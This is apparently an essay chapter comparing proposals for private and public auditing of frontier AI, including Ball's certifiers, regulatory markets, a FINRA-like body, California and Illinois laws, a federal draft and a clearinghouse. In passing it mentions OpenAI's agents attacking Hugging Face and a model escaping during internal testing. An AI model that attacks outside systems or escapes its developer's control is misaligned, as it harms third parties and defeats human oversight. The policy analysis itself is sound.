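These answers favour outside testing but leave unclear where an AI institute fits. Its staff are experts who do not work for the developer, but they are also government employees, so a respondent could reasonably have put them in either group.

In a British survey of 3,513 people, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 88 per cent considered it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Both surveys took place before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so people may now trust officials and companies less.

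## Proposals that divide testing between industry and the state

Most Americans in a Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI, and such experts need not work for the government. Under several proposals, private organizations would do the testing and the state would decide which ones are fit to do so. This appeals to critics of AI institutes because no single public office would hold all the power. The government might also need fewer experts of its own, depending on how much it has to check.

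### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball proposes a detailed scheme in which a legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers, each of which would write its own technical standards. Developers could join voluntarily. A certifier would audit its developers once a year, and those that met its standards would gain protection from tort suits (civil claims for injury or damage) over what other people did with their models. Ball leaves open who would pay the certifiers, though he expects private money to be plentiful.

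A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. People could still sue a developer over its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped during internal testing. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Legislators could also limit the protection to incidents that caused less than, say, $500 million in damage.

Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse and, like other free-market critics, compares AI developers with telephone companies. He adds that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But his proposal includes no such scheme, and a victim of misuse who could not prove at least gross negligence would get nothing from a certified developer.

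If alignment is easy, misuse is one of the main ways AI can harm strangers, so Ball's protection would cover many of the cases in which strangers might sue. The certifier would then have to provide most of the discipline Shavell expected from courts.

Developers might pick the most lenient certifier, just as issuers of securities could shop around for credit ratings before 2008. To discourage this, Ball proposes making a certifier's customers share its penalty. If a developer causes major harm after poor oversight, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer certified by that body loses its protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for laxity.

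Suppose that losing the protection would cost a developer 1 billion dollars, and that a lenient certifier saves it 20 million a year. The developer gains by choosing a stricter certifier only if the chance of revocation is above 2 per cent a year. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and disasters happen once a century, the chance is 1 per cent and the developer does better with the lenient certifier. If the commission's staff had a 5 per cent chance each year of recognizing bad tests, the developer would do better with the stricter one. Ball gives the commission power to investigate and to review licences periodically, but these reviews will find little unless somebody on the staff understands the tests.

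The threat also becomes harder to carry out as certifiers grow. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron fraud, leaving four large auditors. Many observers believe prosecutors decided not to indict KPMG in 2005 because they did not want to reduce that number to three. Two or three certifiers might cover all the leading AI developers, so punishing one could expose half the industry to lawsuits.

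Ball wants to keep the commission's powers narrow to prevent mission creep, and would not let it write broad rules. But he still expects it to need experts. Its members could include the director of NIST or of the US AI institute, and he prefers a federal scheme to state ones partly because the federal government has the most relevant expertise for judging certifiers. Replacing CAISI with Ball's scheme would therefore close one of the offices the scheme could draw on.

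### Regulators that compete for customers

Much of Ball's idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would buy regulation from one of these bodies. In a passage Ball quotes from their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they say companies must choose a regulator but may switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Under Ball's proposal, developers could decline to join.

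Hadfield and Clark try to prevent a race to the bottom by having the government set the safety results that private regulators must achieve and check whether they achieve them. Regulators can then compete on price and method, but not by offering less safety. This could work well for self-driving cars, where a government could set a maximum accident rate and leave the regulator to decide how the cars should meet it.

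It works less well when the harm is rare. Suppose that a careful regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients a 5 per cent chance. After five years the careful regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one a 77 per cent chance, so a government that looked only at disasters could hardly tell them apart.

The government could instead set a target that gives quicker evidence, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. But if a private regulator measures that share to report on its own success, it has a reason to choose easy requests. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance. AI-assisted attacks on power grids are probably a harder case, while errors in medical advice, which are more common, might be an easier one.

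### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry regulator for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, and their fees help pay for its examiners. FINRA can fine firms or bar them from the business, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay its testers industry salaries without asking Congress for money.

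Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that supporters of the idea underestimate how much FINRA relies on the state. FINRA enforces industry-developed standards as well as laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. AI has no equivalent of that body of law or of the SEC.

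Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, believes self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision. It expects a similar body for AI to be weaker still if no public agency supervises it.

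Others find the proposal too regulatory, including Mark Zuckerberg, if reports of his call to President Trump are right. Free-market critics have a good reason to agree. A body that developers must join, and that can bar them from the market, has the control over entry that Stigler thought industries wanted most. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily dominate it, but half a dozen AI developers could write rules for themselves and for every later competitor. Such a body could easily be both too soft on its members, as Better Markets' objection suggests, and too hard on newcomers, as Stigler's theory suggests.

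A supervising agency could reduce both dangers, but only if its staff could tell whether a proposed rule would make models safer or just more expensive to build. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. This would supply the experts, but it would also give one office the broad power that Ball most wants to avoid.

### Auditors in California and Illinois

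California passed two laws on private AI auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, poor cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence.

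SB 813 does not require developers to hire these auditors. A developer that hires one may pay it directly at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying more for a favorable report, but an auditor can still lose its next contract after a harsh one, as auditors in Gujarat could.

The law began much closer to Ball's scheme. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's source. An early version seems to have offered certified developers some protection in civil suits, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). According to the California Assembly's analysis, a later version would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final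 law only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

This gives developers less reason to hire an auditor but preserves victims' right to sue. It could also help the courts. In a case like Walters's, an audit would give the judge a second account of the developer's precautions, though the developer would probably have paid for it.

The second law, AB 1405, deals with the auditors' honesty. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

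An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable audit and apply to the developer days later. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers had much the same opportunity.

Supervision of this kind is not particularly cheap. The agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure is about two-thirds of CAISI's funding for 2026, even though the register does no testing. Registration fees will cover part of the cost.

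Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

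Much of the auditors' work, however, is checking whether a developer has followed a safety framework that it wrote itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Khan (2026) objects to a similar proposal from OpenAI because an audit of compliance with a company's own framework does not test whether the company's public report is complete or its redactions justified. She suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, which would then need staff who can understand it.

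Illinois will soon face this difficulty. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of advanced models. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. An agency without AI specialists could pass on a warning, but it would struggle to tell a serious one from a false alarm.

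### The federal draft

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, would have CAISI supervise auditors. It would apply to advanced developers with revenues above 500 million dollars, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Each developer would have to retain a CAISI-licensed auditor to check whether it had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, which meets part of Khan's objection. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

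A developer that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious loss of independence or for using obsolete methods. To judge whether methods were obsolete, its staff would have to know the current ones, in a field where a test can become too easy within months.

The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without that protection, small firms might refuse to audit a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. But it would also remove one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful and an insurer's reason to watch the auditor, so CAISI's supervision would matter more.

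Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026), defends private auditors as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The draft would still give CAISI, the public institute, 100 million dollars a year and special authority to pay technical experts more, and CAISI would continue to test models itself. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* stresses that developers would not need government approval before release. The sponsors evidently see public expertise and light regulation as compatible.

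The draft contains one useful safeguard against political interference. State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and enforce the rules alongside the federal government, so federal officials who wanted to protect a favoured company would have to consider what 50 other offices might do.

None of this was law by the end of November. The sponsors had split the draft, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July. The audit rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was still before another committee in September. According to Vedomosti, a Democratic majority takes over the House on 3 January 2027. Auditing might well survive the change, since Trahan is a Democrat and Sam Liccardo, also a Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support it.

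### Separating payment from choice

In every arrangement described so far except FINRA's, the developer can choose who examines it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers would pay a fee to fund the system but could not pick a lenient auditor. This resembles the arrangement that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, although the proposal does not by itself provide the repeat measurements that were also part of that experiment.

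The plan's main weakness is that the fee would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, and if two or three large developers left together, the clearinghouse would lose much of its income. Officials might soften the standards to keep them. Congress could solve this by making the fee compulsory, or a government could refuse to buy models from developers that did not take part.

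Assignment could also become politicized gatekeeping if officials sent the harshest auditor to a company they disliked. The federation itself worries about partisan influence on agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*. Choosing randomly among qualified auditors would largely remove this risk, but the clearinghouse would still need to know which auditors were qualified to test, say, whether a model can help with biological weapons.

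### What the supervisor has to know

The arrangements differ most in how much technical judgment they leave to private bodies.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can punish | What the state must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme | Private certifiers | Private certifiers | Private sources, not specified | Certifiers and a public commission | Whether a certifier is competent or negligent |
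| Regulatory markets | Government sets results, private regulators set methods | Private regulators | Developers | Private regulators and government | Whether regulators achieve the results |
| FINRA, for brokers | Congress, the SEC and FINRA | FINRA's examiners | Mostly member firms | FINRA and the SEC | Whether rules and penalties are sound |
| California | State sets criteria for auditors, who propose methods | Private auditors, if a developer wants one | Developers | The state | Whether an auditor's methods are adequate |
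| Illinois | The law and developers' own frameworks | Private auditors | Developers | The state | Whether audits and incident reports are credible |
| Federal draft | Developers' frameworks, with federal minimum standards | Licensed auditors, and CAISI | Developers for audits, Congress for CAISI | Federal and state governments | Whether methods are current and risks acceptable |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for auditors | Accredited auditors | Developers, through a common fee | The clearinghouse, over auditors | Which auditor can test which model |

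A state can do part of the work of overseeing auditors without AI experts. An accountant can check whether an auditor's fee depends on the audit's result, and a lawyer can check whether the auditor owns shares in the developer. Judging an auditor's methods is harder. Withdrawing approval may be hardest, because an auditor about to lose its business will probably sue, and the agency will then have to defend its technical judgment against the auditor's experts.

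Someone who distrusts public expertise could reply that others can make these judgments. Courts settle technical disputes by hearing experts from each side. An insurer that relies on a careless auditor loses its own money, and a strict certifier has an incentive to expose a lax competitor. Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation, offers Underwriters Laboratories as a model in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. Insurers supported it from its early years in the 1890s because they were paying for electrical fires. Manufacturers pay for its tests, just as issuers pay rating agencies, yet its safety mark has remained valuable for over a century.

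This reply is persuasive for harms that are common and easy to trace. Electrical fires are both, so an insurer soon finds out if it has trusted a bad laboratory. Even for electrical safety, the federal workplace safety agency accredits the laboratories whose approval employers rely on. Lorica himself is unsure how an insurance market could price AI risks that are hard to measure and have little history. Competing certifiers cannot show that a rival wrongly passed an unreleased model unless the developer lets them test it too.

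Supervision takes fewer people than direct testing, though the saving is smaller than the reduced workload suggests. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and fully testing one model takes six specialists four weeks, with two specialists each in hacking, biology and the behaviour of agents. Testing all 24 models takes 576 weeks of work, or about 13 people. Repeating a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, takes about 115 weeks, or less than three people's work. But three people cannot supply two specialists in each of three fields, so the supervisor needs at least six. It also needs secure computers and the same access to the models.

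A government could keep a smaller permanent staff by hiring university researchers to repeat the tests when needed, but it would still need someone who could choose the researchers and understand their report. Khan doubts that private auditing is worth the trouble at the industry's present size. There are only about five leading American developers, and she thinks the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private auditing profession that hardly exists yet.

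Her argument is weaker if the government cannot be trusted to publish its findings. White House officials reportedly silenced CAISI, and they would have found it much harder to silence several private auditors whose reports also went to state attorneys general.
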